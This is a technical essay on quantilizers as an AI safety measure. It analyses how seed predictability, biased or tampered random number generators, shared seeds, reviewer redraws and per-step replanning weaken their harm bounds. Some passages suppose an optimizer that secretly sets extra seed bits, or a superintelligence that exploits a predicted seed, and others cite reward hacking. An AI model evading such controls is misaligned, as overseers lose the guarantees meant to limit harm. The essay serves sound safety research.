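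The argument compares the two agents in both directions. The proof that the quantilizer does at least as well as the other agent uses a base distribution that favours strategies with short descriptions, so that any n-bit strategy has a probability of roughly 2^-n. If q is slightly smaller than that, the best n-bit strategy alone fills the eligible fraction, so the quantilizer picks that strategy or one at least as good.

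The argument that the optimizer can do as well uses a fixed list of strategies that a pseudorandom generator has sampled from the base distribution. If the list has a few times 2^n entries, it will almost certainly include a strategy from the top 2^-n fraction. The optimizer can specify that strategy's position with only a few more than n bits.

This claim is convincing about performance, at least for base distributions of the assumed kind, but it doesn't cover hidden costs. The optimizer with a fixed list doesn't keep the quantilizer's cost bound. In the running example, five bits let the optimizer choose among the first 32 actions on a shuffled list. The best of these ranks about 30th on average, compared with 50th for the quantilizer's picks. But the optimizer returns the same action every time, so its factor is 1,000. If the list were randomly reshuffled before each decision, the optimizer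 would become best-of-32, with a factor of at most 32.

A reader replied to the critic that everything depends on the base distribution. Nearly all random motor commands would leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer that starts from them needs an extremely small q to be useful. The reader suggested instead having people operate the robot by joystick, training a model to imitate them, and quantilizing over the model at q = 0.25. If the people succeed half the time, the top quarter of their attempts should all succeed. The reader called this equivalent to a human imitator that takes two bits of its random seed from a superintelligence.

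The 2^k result supports this comparison for harm, since two bits can multiply harm by at most 4, the same bound as at q = 0.25. Performance is also similar. If the superintelligence sees what each of its four settings would produce, and the four attempts are independent, it fails only when all four fail, which happens one time in 16.

But the rest of the imitator's seed has to be random. If those bits are fixed, the superintelligence chooses among the same four attempts every time. If it can predict them and also affect the outside world, it can make the harm depend on which bits are drawn, and limiting its output to two bits no longer limits the expected harm.

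The reader also suggested that the AI might be more likely to use Rowhammer under one design than the other. Rowhammer flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) lists it among the ways an attacker could alter a program's random numbers. An optimizer that supplied two bits openly and secretly set eight more could raise the factor from 4 to 1,024.

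### Copies that share a seed

Two copies of a generator that start from the same seed produce the same sequence, as Dahiya and colleagues point out. Programmers value this because it lets them repeat an experiment exactly. But if a company runs many copies of an agent and leaves a fixed default seed in place, copies that face the same decision will all take the same action.

Suppose 100 copies of a quantilizer face the same choice, and the eligible actions include a harmful one that costs 1,000 and that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of drawing. Each copy's expected cost is 10, so the expected total is 1,000 with or without a shared seed, because expected costs add up even when the draws are linked. With separate seeds, one copy does harm on average, and more than five almost never do. With a shared seed, there is a 99 per cent chance that no copy does harm and a 1 per cent chance that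 all 100 do, for a total cost of 100,000.

This calculation assumes that the harms simply add up. Some harms occur only if many agents act alike. One copy selling a share may have no effect, for instance, while ten copies selling it at once could start a panic. For one particular eligible action, the chances are:

| Who chooses | Both of 2 take the action | At least 10 of 100 take it |
|---|---|---|
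| Humans, independently | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 60 quadrillion |
| Quantilizers with separate seeds | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 13 million |
| Quantilizers with one seed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Separate seeds already allow a factor of 100 for the pair, and a shared seed raises this to 10,000. If the harm comes from the copies all taking the same action, whatever that action is, a shared seed makes it certain. For example, a hundred navigation programs with the same seed will all send their drivers down the same side street and block it every time.

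Sharing a seed can also prevent harm. Two cars that meet on a narrow road can pass if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right. If each car picks a side at random, they collide half the time with separate seeds and never with a shared seed.

Designers who want the copies to act differently could number them from 0 to 99, add each copy's number to one shared random seed, and use the last two digits of the sum to choose that copy's action. Each copy still takes any given eligible action with probability 1/100, so its safety bound holds. No two copies take the same action, so exactly one does harm. But the group now takes all 100 eligible actions at once, which would be a serious mistake if two of them were dangerous in combination.

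### Other guarantees that failed with their generators

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that attacks a quantilizer through its seed, but researchers have studied bad randomness in other systems with probabilistic guarantees. Dahiya and colleagues studied it in randomised smoothing, which protects image classifiers against pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool them. The method makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and takes the classifier's most common answer. It uses the frequency of that answer to calculate a certified radius, which is how much someone could alter the picture without changing the answer. With the usual settings, the certified radius has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, provided the noise follows a bell curve.

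Dahiya and colleagues secretly changed the generator in NumPy, a common numerical library, so that it turned negative noise values positive, and then certified 500 pictures. When the generator flipped every negative value, the certified radius was up to 81 times too large, and it was at least 1.5 times too large for 28 per cent of the pictures whose label hadn't changed. When it flipped only one negative value in five, the radii were still up to 18 times too large, and 9 per cent were at least 1.5 times too large. Earlier work on another set of pictures had found that an attacker can fool the classifier 17 per cent of the time at 1.5 times the true radius and 53 per cent at twice the radius.

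The milder attack was hard to notice. The system still correctly classified 363 of the 374 pictures it had classified correctly with unaltered noise. Three of the tests that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes for random number generators reliably detected the altered generator when given a million bits. But NIST's recommended minimum for those three tests is 100 bits, and the pass rate fell clearly only above 100,000 bits.

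This attacker distorted the noise instead of predicting it, and needed access to the generator's code. Dahiya and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption but cite a precedent. The US National Security Agency got a generator with a hidden weakness into an official standard, and a widely used encryption library made it the default despite researchers' warnings. Such a weakness is meant to let whoever planted it predict the generator's future output.

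Differential privacy is a closer parallel to the quantilizer. It adds noise to statistics to limit how much the published result reveals about whether a particular person's data was included. For any set of results, the probability with that person's data must be at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small δ. If δ is 0 and e^ε is 10, this is the same kind of cap that a 0.1-quantilizer places on its actions. Someone who knows the seed can calculate the noise and subtract it from the published result.

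Prabhu and colleagues describe how this could happen in TensorFlow Federated, a system for training one model on many people's devices. The system takes its noise seed from the server's clock and changes it predictably each round. A dishonest participant could therefore search the 10 million possible start times and then remove the noise from the shared updates. Those updates could reveal other participants' private data.

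They also checked whether the auditing tool DeltaSiege could detect an insecure generator. In one comparison, it reported privacy violations in 36 of 60 runs with a secure generator and 32 of 60 with an ordinary one, so its reports didn't distinguish the two. An audit of a quantilizer's actions could fail in the same way. Over 10,000 decisions, an inspector would see each of the 100 eligible actions about 100 times, whether or not a rival had known every choice in advance.

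## How good the randomness has to be

If nobody can predict the agent's draw, the expected harm should be about the same whether a radioactive atom or a computer program produced it. Barak argues in *Pseudorandomness*, his lecture notes on cryptography, that randomness depends largely on the observer. The movements of the planets, for example, looked arbitrary until astronomers learned to predict them.

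Physical processes have flaws too. Barak mentions that a tossed coin may have about a 51 per cent chance of repeating the previous result. Someone who chose an action by tossing such a coin 20 times would get 20 heads about 1.5 times as often as with a perfect coin. Designers therefore need to know how much each kind of imperfection adds to the bound.

### Pseudorandom draws

People used to judge generators by a fixed set of statistical tests, such as whether 0s and 1s come up equally often. *Pseudorandomness* (Vadhan, 2012) surveys the theory that replaced this approach. Its chapter *Pseudorandom Generators* explains that passing such tests doesn't guarantee that a generator will work in other applications. Most classical generators, including the kind in the standard C library, fail in some applications.

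Under the modern definition, a generator is secure for a computing budget t and an advantage ε if no test that runs within t has an advantage above ε. A test is any program that reads a string of bits and outputs yes or no. Its advantage is the difference between its chance of outputting yes on the generator's output and its chance of outputting yes on a truly random string.

This definition leads to a cost bound. Suppose no action costs more than M, and pick any threshold x between 0 and M. One possible test feeds its string to the agent's selection procedure and answers yes if the chosen action costs at least x. If this test fits within the budget, replacing true randomness with the generator changes the chance of a yes by at most ε. Adding up these chances over all thresholds from 0 to M gives the expected cost, which can therefore rise by at most εM:

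E_G[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q + εM

Here E_G[c] is the agent's expected cost when it uses the generator. The designers still don't need to know the cost function, because the definition covers programs with any facts built in. It's enough that some program within the budget computes c, even if nobody has written it.

If ε is 2^-40, about one in a trillion, the extra term is about a billionth in the running example, where M is 1,000. If M, the harm from the worst action, were 10^12 units, the term would be about 0.9, and the ceiling would rise from 10 to 10.9. If M were 10^15, the term would be about 909, far more than the original ceiling.

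Very large costs matter because the quantilizer's bound depends on them being rare. An action with a cost of 10^15 and a base probability of 10^-15 adds only 1 to the base expected cost, and a true 0.1-quantilizer takes it with probability at most 10^-14. But the generator may shift any probability by up to ε, however small that probability is, which makes the limit for this action about 92 times higher. A more secure generator that reduces ε by a factor of about 1,000 allows M to be about 1,000 times larger, but if harm has no upper limit, the bound is infinite.

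An agent that makes many decisions from one seed needs a smaller ε. Barak shows how to extend a generator's output by using part of each result as the next seed. The errors from each step add up in the proof, so after a million steps the advantage could be a million times ε. If the whole sequence of decisions could do 10^12 units of harm, the extra term would be about 900,000.

The budget also has to cover the agent's own selection procedure, which may involve an enormous search. There is a weaker bound for agents whose search is too large. Suppose the generator supplies a pool of candidates, and the agent makes none of them more than 1/q times as likely as it is in that pool. The test then only has to calculate the cost of a single candidate, and

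expected cost ≤ (E_γ[c] + εM)/q

With M = 10^12, the ceiling is about 19. *A New Approximate Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography* (2015) discusses the dense model theorem, a closely related result that defines a "dense" distribution as one that obeys the quantilizer's cap. If the pool looks random, a selection that obeys the cap looks like a selection made under the same cap from a truly random pool. Any test's advantage in telling the two cases apart grows by a factor proportional to 1/q.

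All of this assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved. According to Vadhan's chapter, efficient cryptographic generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large numbers seems to be one, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the factors. A proof that such generators exist would also settle whether P equals NP. The quantilizer's original theorem doesn't depend on any such conjecture.

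### What a short seed leaves out

The bound with εM no longer covers every cost function, because a seed of s bits has only 2^s possible values and can't lead to more than 2^s actions. In the running example this is easy to deal with. Suppose each decision gets a fresh random seed, and the agent divides the seed by 100 and uses the remainder to choose one of the 100 eligible actions:

| Seed length | Seeds leading to each action | Ceiling on expected cost |
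|---|---|---|
| 7 bits | 1 or 2 | 15.6 |
| 8 bits | 2 or 3 | 11.7 |
| 16 bits | 655 or 656 | 10.01 |
| 32 bits | About 43 million | 10.00000001 |

These ceilings hold for every non-negative cost function with a base expected cost of 1, because the agent uses the seed directly and doesn't stretch it.

A 128-bit seed can be too small when the agent samples complete plans. If a plan has 100 steps with ten options at each, there are 10^100 plans, but the seed can reach at most about 3.4 × 10^38 of them. Suppose every reachable plan has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0. If all plans are equally likely under the base distribution, a human would almost never pick a reachable one, while the agent always does. The agent's expected cost is then about 10^61 times the base expected cost, whereas a true 0.1-quantilizer's is at most 10 times.

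Barak uses the same idea to show that no generator can pass every test. A test with unlimited time can try every seed and accept a string if any seed produces it. Even if the generator adds only one bit to its seed, this test always accepts the generator's output but accepts a truly random string at most half the time.

No test could realistically try all 2^128 values of a 128-bit seed, but it can try some of them. A test that tries 2^80 seeds has an advantage of about 2^-48. To keep that test's advantage to at most ε = 2^-40, the seed needs at least 120 bits.

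Computer scientists sometimes use a pseudorandom generator to remove randomness from an algorithm. If the algorithm answers a yes-or-no question correctly at least two times in three, they can run it on every seed of a good generator and take the majority answer. This method doesn't work for a quantilizer, because running the quantilizer on every seed would produce a list in which each eligible action appeared about as often as under Q, and the agent would still have to draw one at random.

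### Efficient and learnable cost functions

A commenter on Taylor's 2015 post suggested requiring the bound only for cost functions that are efficient to compute and possible to learn. The commenter doubted that any practical algorithm could sample like a quantilizer in general, or that designers could train one without access to the true costs. Under the weaker requirement, designers could train two systems together, one to choose actions and the other to look for a cost function on which the first does badly.

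Another participant proposed a betting game that doesn't require learning any costs. One system, the bettor, sees an action that is equally likely to come from the agent or from the base distribution, and can bet that it came from the agent. For q = 0.1, a correct bet could win 1 and a wrong bet lose 10. The expected profit from betting on action a is then proportional to Q(a) − 10 · γ(a), which is never positive for a 0.1-quantilizer. If the bettor makes a steady profit, the agent must be taking some actions more than ten times as often as a human would. But the bettor can't learn much about actions that almost never come up in training, and those may be the most harmful.

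Restricting the bound to efficient cost functions seems reasonable for most harms. A market crash depends on prices and traders' reactions, and nothing in that process tries out 2^128 seeds. Harm is very unlikely to fall on exactly the reachable plans unless somebody knows the seed or has broken the generator. The computing budget should therefore allow for the most powerful computers that could influence the harm.

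Restricting the bound to costs that can be learned from examples excludes much more than restricting it to costs that a short program can compute. Vadhan's chapter describes pseudorandom functions, which are quick to compute with a secret key but, if one-way functions exist, practically impossible to learn from examples. Suppose a trade triggers a hidden fault only when its reference number satisfies a formula that uses a secret key. A system that learned costs from examples would probably miss this fault, because past faults would give no usable clue about the next one. The bound with the εM term still covers it, since a short program with the key built in can compute the harm.

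*Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2008) proves a theorem that partly answers the reader's doubt about sampling, although the paper isn't about agents. The theorem uses min-entropy, a measure of unpredictability based on the most likely value. A distribution has at least m bits of min-entropy if no value has a probability above 2^-m. If the base distribution makes all n-bit strings equally likely and q = 2^-k, the quantilizer's output distribution has at least n − k bits of min-entropy.

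According to the theorem, any such distribution has an efficiently sampled stand-in with the same guaranteed min-entropy, and no test of a chosen size can tell the two apart with an advantage above ε. The stand-in therefore obeys the quantilizer's cap exactly, and the cost bound holds for every cost function. The approximation affects usefulness instead, but if a small enough program computes the proxy utility on a scale from 0 to 1, the stand-in's expected proxy utility differs from the quantilizer's by at most about ε.

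This is a better trade-off than the reader proposed, but the sampling program can be very large. Its size grows with 1/q and 1/ε, so it may be impractical when q is one in a million, the sort of case the reader had in mind. It also has to be larger than the tests it passes. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, avoid a similar limit for random yes-or-no functions. Their simulators pass tests much larger than themselves, but only for a fixed advantage such as 1 per cent. An error of that size might be acceptable in proxy utility, but if ε were 1 per cent, the εM term would add 10 billion units when M is 10^12.

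### Biased seeds

A generator also needs a random seed, and the hardware that supplies it may be biased. Suppose that no seed is more than 2^Δ times as likely as it would be under a uniform choice. An action's probability is the total probability of the seeds that lead to it, so it can also grow by a factor of at most 2^Δ:

probability of a ≤ 2^Δ · γ(a)/q

The factor in the cost bound becomes 2^Δ/q. Here Δ is the number of bits of min-entropy that the seed lacks.

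For example, suppose each bit of a 20-bit seed has a 0.55 probability of being 1. The most likely seed, all ones, is then 1.1^20, or about 6.7, times as likely as it would be with fair bits. The seed is therefore about 2.75 bits short of full min-entropy, and the ceiling for the 0.1-quantilizer rises from 10 to 67.

The actual increase is smaller in the running example, where about 10,500 seeds lead to each eligible action. Even if the most likely 1 per cent of all seeds all led to the harmful action, the agent would take it 2.9 per cent of the time, for an expected cost of 29. But the general factor grows quickly with the length of the seed, and the same bias in a 128-bit seed makes it about 200,000.

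Cryptographers have the same problem with secret keys that are less random than they should be. Dodis and Yu (2013), in *Overcoming Weak Expectations*, prove that if a key is d bits short of full min-entropy, the expected value of any non-negative function of the key is at most 2^d times what it would be with a perfectly random key. The one-line proof works the same way as the quantilizer's. For example, such a key makes digital signatures at most 2^d times easier to forge.

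Like the quantilizer's costs, the function must not be negative. One example is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining each bit with a random bit of the key. If the first bit of the key is always 0, the key lacks only one bit of min-entropy, but anyone can read the first bit of the message. An eavesdropper's score, the chance of a correct guess minus one half, can be negative. It averages zero with a perfect key but one half with this one, so no finite factor can bound the increase.

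A second inequality in the paper allows negative values by using the average square of the function. The same argument gives a quantilizer bound that works when actions may do unmeasured good:

expected cost ≤ √(E_γ[c²]/q)

Suppose one of the 1,000 actions has a cost of 1,000, another has a cost of −1,000, and the rest have a cost of 0. The average squared cost is 2,000, so this bound is about 141. The earlier extension of the theorem, which adds m to every cost, gives a bound of 9,000. With the biased 20-bit seed, this bound rises from 141 to about 367. Designers would need to estimate the average squared cost under the base distribution, which is hard when disasters are rare.

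If a biased seed feeds a pseudorandom generator, the bias multiplies both the quantilizer's original bound and the generator's error. For non-negative costs, the expected cost is at most 2^Δ · (E_γ[c]/q + εM). With ε = 2^-40 and M = 10^12, this ceiling is about 73 for the 20-bit bias and more than 2 million for the 128-bit seed.

### Removing the bias

Designers can reduce this factor by collecting more biased bits than they need and hashing them into a shorter seed. *Leftover Hash Lemma, Revisited* (Barak, Dodis and colleagues, 2011) studies how well this works. The method picks a hash function at random from a suitable family and applies it to the biased bits. If the biased bits have L more bits of min-entropy than the output has bits, no test, even with unlimited time, can distinguish the output from uniform bits with an advantage above √(2^-L). Designers can publish the hash function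 as long as the biased bits don't depend on it.

To get an advantage of 2^-40, L has to be 80. Each bit in the example has about 0.86 bits of min-entropy, so designers need about 130 biased bits to make a 32-bit seed of this quality.

For rare harms, they can manage with fewer. Barak and colleagues point out that a forger almost never succeeds against a good signature scheme, so a general bound for all tests is too pessimistic. Their sharper bound also applies to an agent that rarely does serious harm. In the quantilizer's terms, imperfect hashing adds at most

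√(M · E_Q[c] · 2^-L)

to the expected cost. If M is 10^12, E_Q[c] is 10 and L is only 40, this is about 3 units, while the general bound allows about 950,000. About 84 biased bits are then enough for the 32-bit seed.

### Errors in the sampler

The agent's sampler may also draw from a distribution that is only close to Q. The usual measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of actions. If the distance is at most δ, the sampler has moved at most δ of the probability to other actions. In the worst case, it moves all of δ from actions with zero cost to one with cost M, which adds δM to the expected cost. In the running example, an error of δ = 0.01 could double the harmful action's probability from 1 to 2 per cent and the expected cost from 10 to 20.

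The term has the same form as εM, but it applies to every cost function with values up to M, because total variation distance accounts for all tests, however long they take to run. Unlike the factor 2^Δ, it gives no useful bound if costs have no upper limit.

The two measures can give very different answers about the same fault. Suppose one bit of a seed is stuck at 1, or a sampler picks from Q except that once in a million decisions it takes an action no human would ever take:

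| Fault | Ceiling from the probability ratio | Ceiling from distance, M = 1,000 | Ceiling from distance, M = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed bit is stuck | 20 | 510 | About 500 billion |
| One decision in a million is arbitrary | None | 10.001 | About 1 million |

The stuck bit moves half of the seed's probability, a large enough distance to change the agent's behavior noticeably. But it makes no seed more than twice as likely, so the agent's expected harm at most doubles. The other sampler is almost indistinguishable from a correct one in everyday use, yet it could cause a disaster that the base distribution never would.

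Trained networks are prone to this second fault. Many use a softmax to turn scores into probabilities, which gives every action on the list a nonzero probability. If a network gives a probability of 10^-8 to an action that humans take once in 10^15 decisions, the error adds almost nothing to the total variation distance but makes the action ten million times as likely.

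## What may be done after the draw

Even with a perfect sampler, the agent might not perform the action it drew. An operator may refuse the action, ask for another one, or choose a favourite from several draws. Each of these steps can change how likely the agent is to end up with a given action, and can therefore change the factor in the cost bound.

### Refusing an action

Suppose a reviewer looks at each drawn action before the agent performs it. If the reviewer vetoes the action, the agent takes a fixed default action d, such as doing nothing. If v is the probability of a veto, then

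expected cost ≤ E_γ[c]/q + v · c(d)

A veto can only move probability from the drawn action to the default. Actions that pass review still stay within the cap, but the default adds harm whenever the agent falls back on it. In the running example, if the default causes 2 units of harm and the reviewer vetoes 30 per cent of drawn actions, the ceiling on expected harm rises from 10 to 10.6 units.

This holds even if the reviewer wants to do harm. A reviewer who vetoed everything except the harmful action would still need the agent to draw it, which happens 1 per cent of the time. A rival who sees the draw can raise the expected cost to 1,000, but only by changing how harmful the action is, which a reviewer who can only refuse cannot do.

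If the designers measure an action's cost by how much worse it is than doing nothing, doing nothing has a cost of 0. They can use the base distribution to bound the cost of other defaults. For example, if a human would take the default in half of all decisions, its cost is at most twice the expected cost under the base distribution.

The designers have to fix the default in advance. If a reviewer could also choose the default, they could veto every action and substitute the same favourite each time, and the factor would be 1,000.

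Vetoing part of a plan is also risky. Suppose the plan is to close a valve, replace a filter and reopen the valve. If the reviewer vetoes only the last step, the agent carries out a plan that it never drew and that perhaps no human would follow. It is safer to accept or refuse the whole plan, or to give interrupted plans a safe ending.

### Drawing again

A reviewer who keeps refusing may leave the agent doing nothing most of the time. The obvious remedy is to draw again until the reviewer accepts an action. Let r(a) be the chance that the reviewer accepts action a, and p the share of all draws that the reviewer accepts. The agent then ends up with action a with probability

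Q(a) · r(a)/p ≤ γ(a)/(q · p)

The factor is now 1/(qp), which is 50 if q = 0.1 and p = 0.2. A veto moves the refused probability to the default, whereas a redraw moves it to the actions the reviewer accepts. An operator who considers the draw a pointless risk could refuse every action until the top-ranked one came up. In the running example, p would then be 0.01, the factor would be 1,000, and the agent would be a maximizer.

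Operators can also limit the number of redraws. Suppose the reviewer accepts 20 of the 100 eligible actions and has mistakenly included the harmful one. If the default is harmless:

| After a refusal | Average number of draws | Chance of the harmful action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the default | 1 | 1% | 10 |
| Draw once more, then take the default | 1.8 | 1.8% | 18 |
| Draw up to four more times, then take the default | 3.4 | 3.4% | 34 |
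| Keep drawing until the reviewer accepts | 5 | 5% | 50 |

Excluding the cost of the default, the ceiling on expected cost is the base expected cost multiplied by the average number of draws per decision and divided by q. As with best-of-n, the agent can only take an action that has been drawn. If it makes five independent draws per decision on average, it draws each action a an average of 5 · Q(a) times per decision.

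The same rule covers drawing m times and keeping the action with the highest proxy utility, which gives a factor of m/q by the union bound. This holds no matter who chooses or why, so an operator who picks a favourite from five drawn plans also raises the factor from 10 to at most 50. To check this rule, operators only have to count the draws, including those they threw away.

The drawn action may also be to start another program that does the rest of the work. MIRI discusses the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because a maximizer is a very effective way to reach a threshold. For a quantilizer, starting a maximizer is an action like any other, and the harm that follows counts as harm from that action. If a human would do it once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer does it at most once in 100,000. This protection is weaker if the people whose behavior the base distribution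 describes often hand their work to powerful optimizers.

### What a good reviewer adds

So far we have assumed that the reviewer cannot recognize harm. Suppose instead that the reviewer accepts any given harmful action with probability at most f. A veto with a harmless default then multiplies the ceiling by f. Redrawing multiplies it by f/p, so redrawing reduces harm only if the reviewer accepts harmful actions less often than actions in general.

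In the running example, a reviewer who vetoes nine in ten harmful actions lowers the ceiling from 10 to 1. If the agent instead redraws after each veto, it always has an action to take, and the ceiling is 1.1 when the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of all draws. If the reviewer accepts only 20 per cent, the ceiling with redraws is 5.

These lower ceilings apply only to harms the reviewer can recognize. For any other harm, redrawing raises the ceiling to 11 in the first case and to 50 in the second. Designers can measure p by counting refusals, but they can't measure f for a harm nobody has thought of. It therefore seems reasonable to allow redraws when the reviewer refuses few actions, and to use the default when it refuses many. The acceptance rate has to be high in each kind of situation, because the average can be high even if the reviewer accepts almost nothing in a few of them.

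Experiments with computer code show how redrawing can go wrong even without an opponent. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models keep writing programs until one passed a set of unit tests, which are short automatic checks. They then ran much more thorough tests to find programs that had passed the first set but were wrong. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often.

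Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a value of 1 to each correct program, a penalty of between 0 and 8 to each wrong program that passed the tests, and a value of 0 to returning no program. Even when computing was free, the best limit on the number of attempts was often below 10. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems a program that passes is more often wrong. When the penalty was above 1, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero. These models weren't quantilizers, but the experiment has the same structure as redrawing a limited number of times and then falling back on a harmless default.

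Redrawing can't cause this kind of error if the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that checks mathematical proofs. Most checkers aren't that good, but most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate one, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out. Asking a poor checker twice may not help much. Two reviews that each miss one harmful action in ten would together miss one in 100 if their errors were independent, but still one in ten if they shared the same blind spot. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore measures a checker's errors, and the correlation between repeated checks, to determine how much to rely on it.

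### Two games and a million trades

An agent that makes several decisions also draws several times, even if nobody refuses a draw. Taylor gives an example of two games in which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution makes all numbers equally likely. A 12.5 per cent quantilizer can treat the games separately, so that both numbers are at least 0.875. It can also make one draw from the best 12.5 per cent of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

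Now suppose that all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries. Separate draws produce one every time, 64 times as often, while the single draw over pairs produces one in eight tries, only 8 times as often. The separate draws do earn more utility in return:

| How the agent chooses the two numbers | Average total utility | Factor |
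|---|---|---|
| From the base distribution | 1 | 1 |
| One draw from the best 12.5% of pairs | 1.67 | 8 |
| A separate 12.5% draw in each game | 1.875 | 64 |
| One draw from the best 1/64 of pairs | 1.88 | 64 |

The last row shows that designers willing to accept a factor of 64 would still do slightly better with a single draw over pairs.

For T separate draws, the factor is (1/q)^T, which is 10 billion for ten draws with q = 0.1. To keep the overall factor at 10, the agent would need q = 0.79 for ten draws or q = 0.977 for 100. With 100 draws, it would exclude only the worst 2.3 per cent of its options each time, which leaves very little room to improve on the base distribution.

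Taylor's other example shows how harm can come entirely from a pattern of actions. A trading agent buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and each choice has a probability of one half under the base distribution. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the sequence as a program. If the trades encode a dangerous AI, the computer starts that AI.

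Each trade in that sequence is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, so someone who checked the trades one at a time would conclude that the agent could do at most twice the usual harm. But the base distribution produces the whole sequence with probability 1 in 2^1,000,000. Taylor doesn't think separate quantilization would lead to this outcome, since an agent that picks each trade for its profit has no reason to spell out a program. But she points out that checking each decision separately would not rule it out.

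### One draw for the whole task

The simplest way to keep a factor of 1/q over a long task is to draw once for the whole task. Carey treats the tasks in the 2019 experiments this way in theory, taking the "action" to be a complete policy, which fixes what the agent will do in every situation it may meet. The agent can then respond to events as they happen, because its responses were part of the policy it drew.

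The agent doesn't have to make all its random choices at the start. In the game with pairs, it could draw the first number, and then draw the second from those that complete an eligible pair. After a 0.6, the second number must be at least 0.9, but after a 1 it can be anything from 0.5 up. This produces the same distribution over pairs as a single draw, provided the agent draws each first number as often as a single draw of the pair would.

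An agent that replans loses this protection. Suppose it draws a 100-step plan from the top tenth, carries out the first step, and then draws a new plan from the top tenth of plans for the remaining 99 steps. Each new draw can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by up to another factor of ten, even though a correct quantilizer produced every plan.

Drawing whole policies is also of little use if the base distribution contains too many bad ones. Everitt and colleagues describe a world with one corrupt state that shows a very high reward and has many routes in and out. Nearly all the best-scoring policies may then get their reward from that state, so a random choice among them only decides which route the agent takes. In their remedy, the agent finds groups of states that don't overlap, each of which can give some policy a steady reward. It then picks a state at random from these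 groups and follows the policy for that state's group. They offer this only as theory, because the agent would first have to estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state.

### When separate draws are acceptable

Separate draws are safe if the total harm is simply the sum of the harms from each decision, and no decision affects the situations that come later. The theorem then applies to each decision, and adding up the results gives

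expected total cost ≤ (base expected total cost)/q

The factor stays at 1/q for any number of decisions, even if the draws aren't independent of one another, as with copies that share a seed. An agent that answers unrelated customer questions may come close to meeting these conditions.

The condition about later situations is easy to overlook. Suppose a person on a cliff path steps towards the edge one time in ten, and ten such steps in a row lead over it. The chance that the person's first ten steps all go that way is one in 10 billion. If a step towards the edge always ranks highest on the proxy, a 0.1-quantilizer that draws separately at each step takes it every time and is over the edge after ten steps. All the harm here comes from a single state, being over the edge, so adding it up correctly doesn't help.

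*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports a similar effect in a simulator of patients with diabetes. The proxy included the price of insulin, and a trained policy learned to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. At each moment its choices looked much like the base policy's, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost none of the possible penalties on differences between the policies' choices can guarantee good results in general. It suggests instead penalizing differences in the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action.

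In the diabetes simulator, the base policy scored −72.6 on the true objective (in thousands, where higher is better). The best policies with a penalty on choices scored about −73 and −75, and the best one with a penalty on occupancy scored −47.6. Training on the true objective gave −43.4. Laidlaw's team reported results at the best penalty strength for each method, which would be harder to pick for designers who don't know the true objective. The team's preferred penalty, like a KL penalty, is based on an average, so it can let a very rare state become much more likely.

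*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) raises a further objection. A penalty on occupancy has to be strong enough to make exploiting the proxy unattractive, but weak enough to leave real improvements worthwhile. In tests on small grid worlds, often no strength did both. The tests compared only a few trained policies, so a better policy might have existed in some of these cases.

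### Quantilal policies

The quantilizer's own cap can also apply to states, as in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018). The paper uses a finite Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions, and in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a known reward and may also have an unknown, nonnegative penalty. A trusted reference policy σ replaces the base distribution, and its average penalty is at most 1.

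Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that a policy π spends in state s, counting later steps for less. The worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state where π exceeds the reference policy by the largest factor, just as in Taylor's converse. The policy's guaranteed value is therefore

average reward − η · (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) over all states)

where η sets how much a unit of penalty matters. A quantilal policy is one that makes this guaranteed value as high as possible. On the cliff path, walking to the edge every time would make the ratio enormous, so a quantilal policy would do it only if η were tiny.

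Kosoy's results make these policies look quite practical. A quantilal policy needs to depend only on the current state and the time. If each later step counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before, it needs to depend only on the current state. A program can then find an exact quantilal policy in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. It uses linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The program finds the best share of time to spend on each combination of state and action, subject to what the transitions allow, and converts those shares into probabilities for each action.

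An ordinary optimal policy in such a model can always be deterministic, but Kosoy notes that a quantilal policy sometimes can't be. Suppose the agent's first move takes it into one of 1,000 rooms, where it stays forever, and the reference policy picks each room with equal probability. The best room has a reward of 100, each next-best room has a reward 0.2 lower, and η is 1. Ignoring the time before the first move, this matches the earlier example in which proxy utility fell by 0.2 with each rank. The quantilal policy picks at random among the best 100 rooms, as a 0.1-quantilizer would, and again guarantees 80.1. The best deterministic policy spends all its time in one room and guarantees only −900.

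If the agent could change rooms at every step, cycling through the best 100 would give nearly the same guarantee over a long period, because penalties in this model don't depend on time. Randomness matters most when the agent can't reverse its choice.

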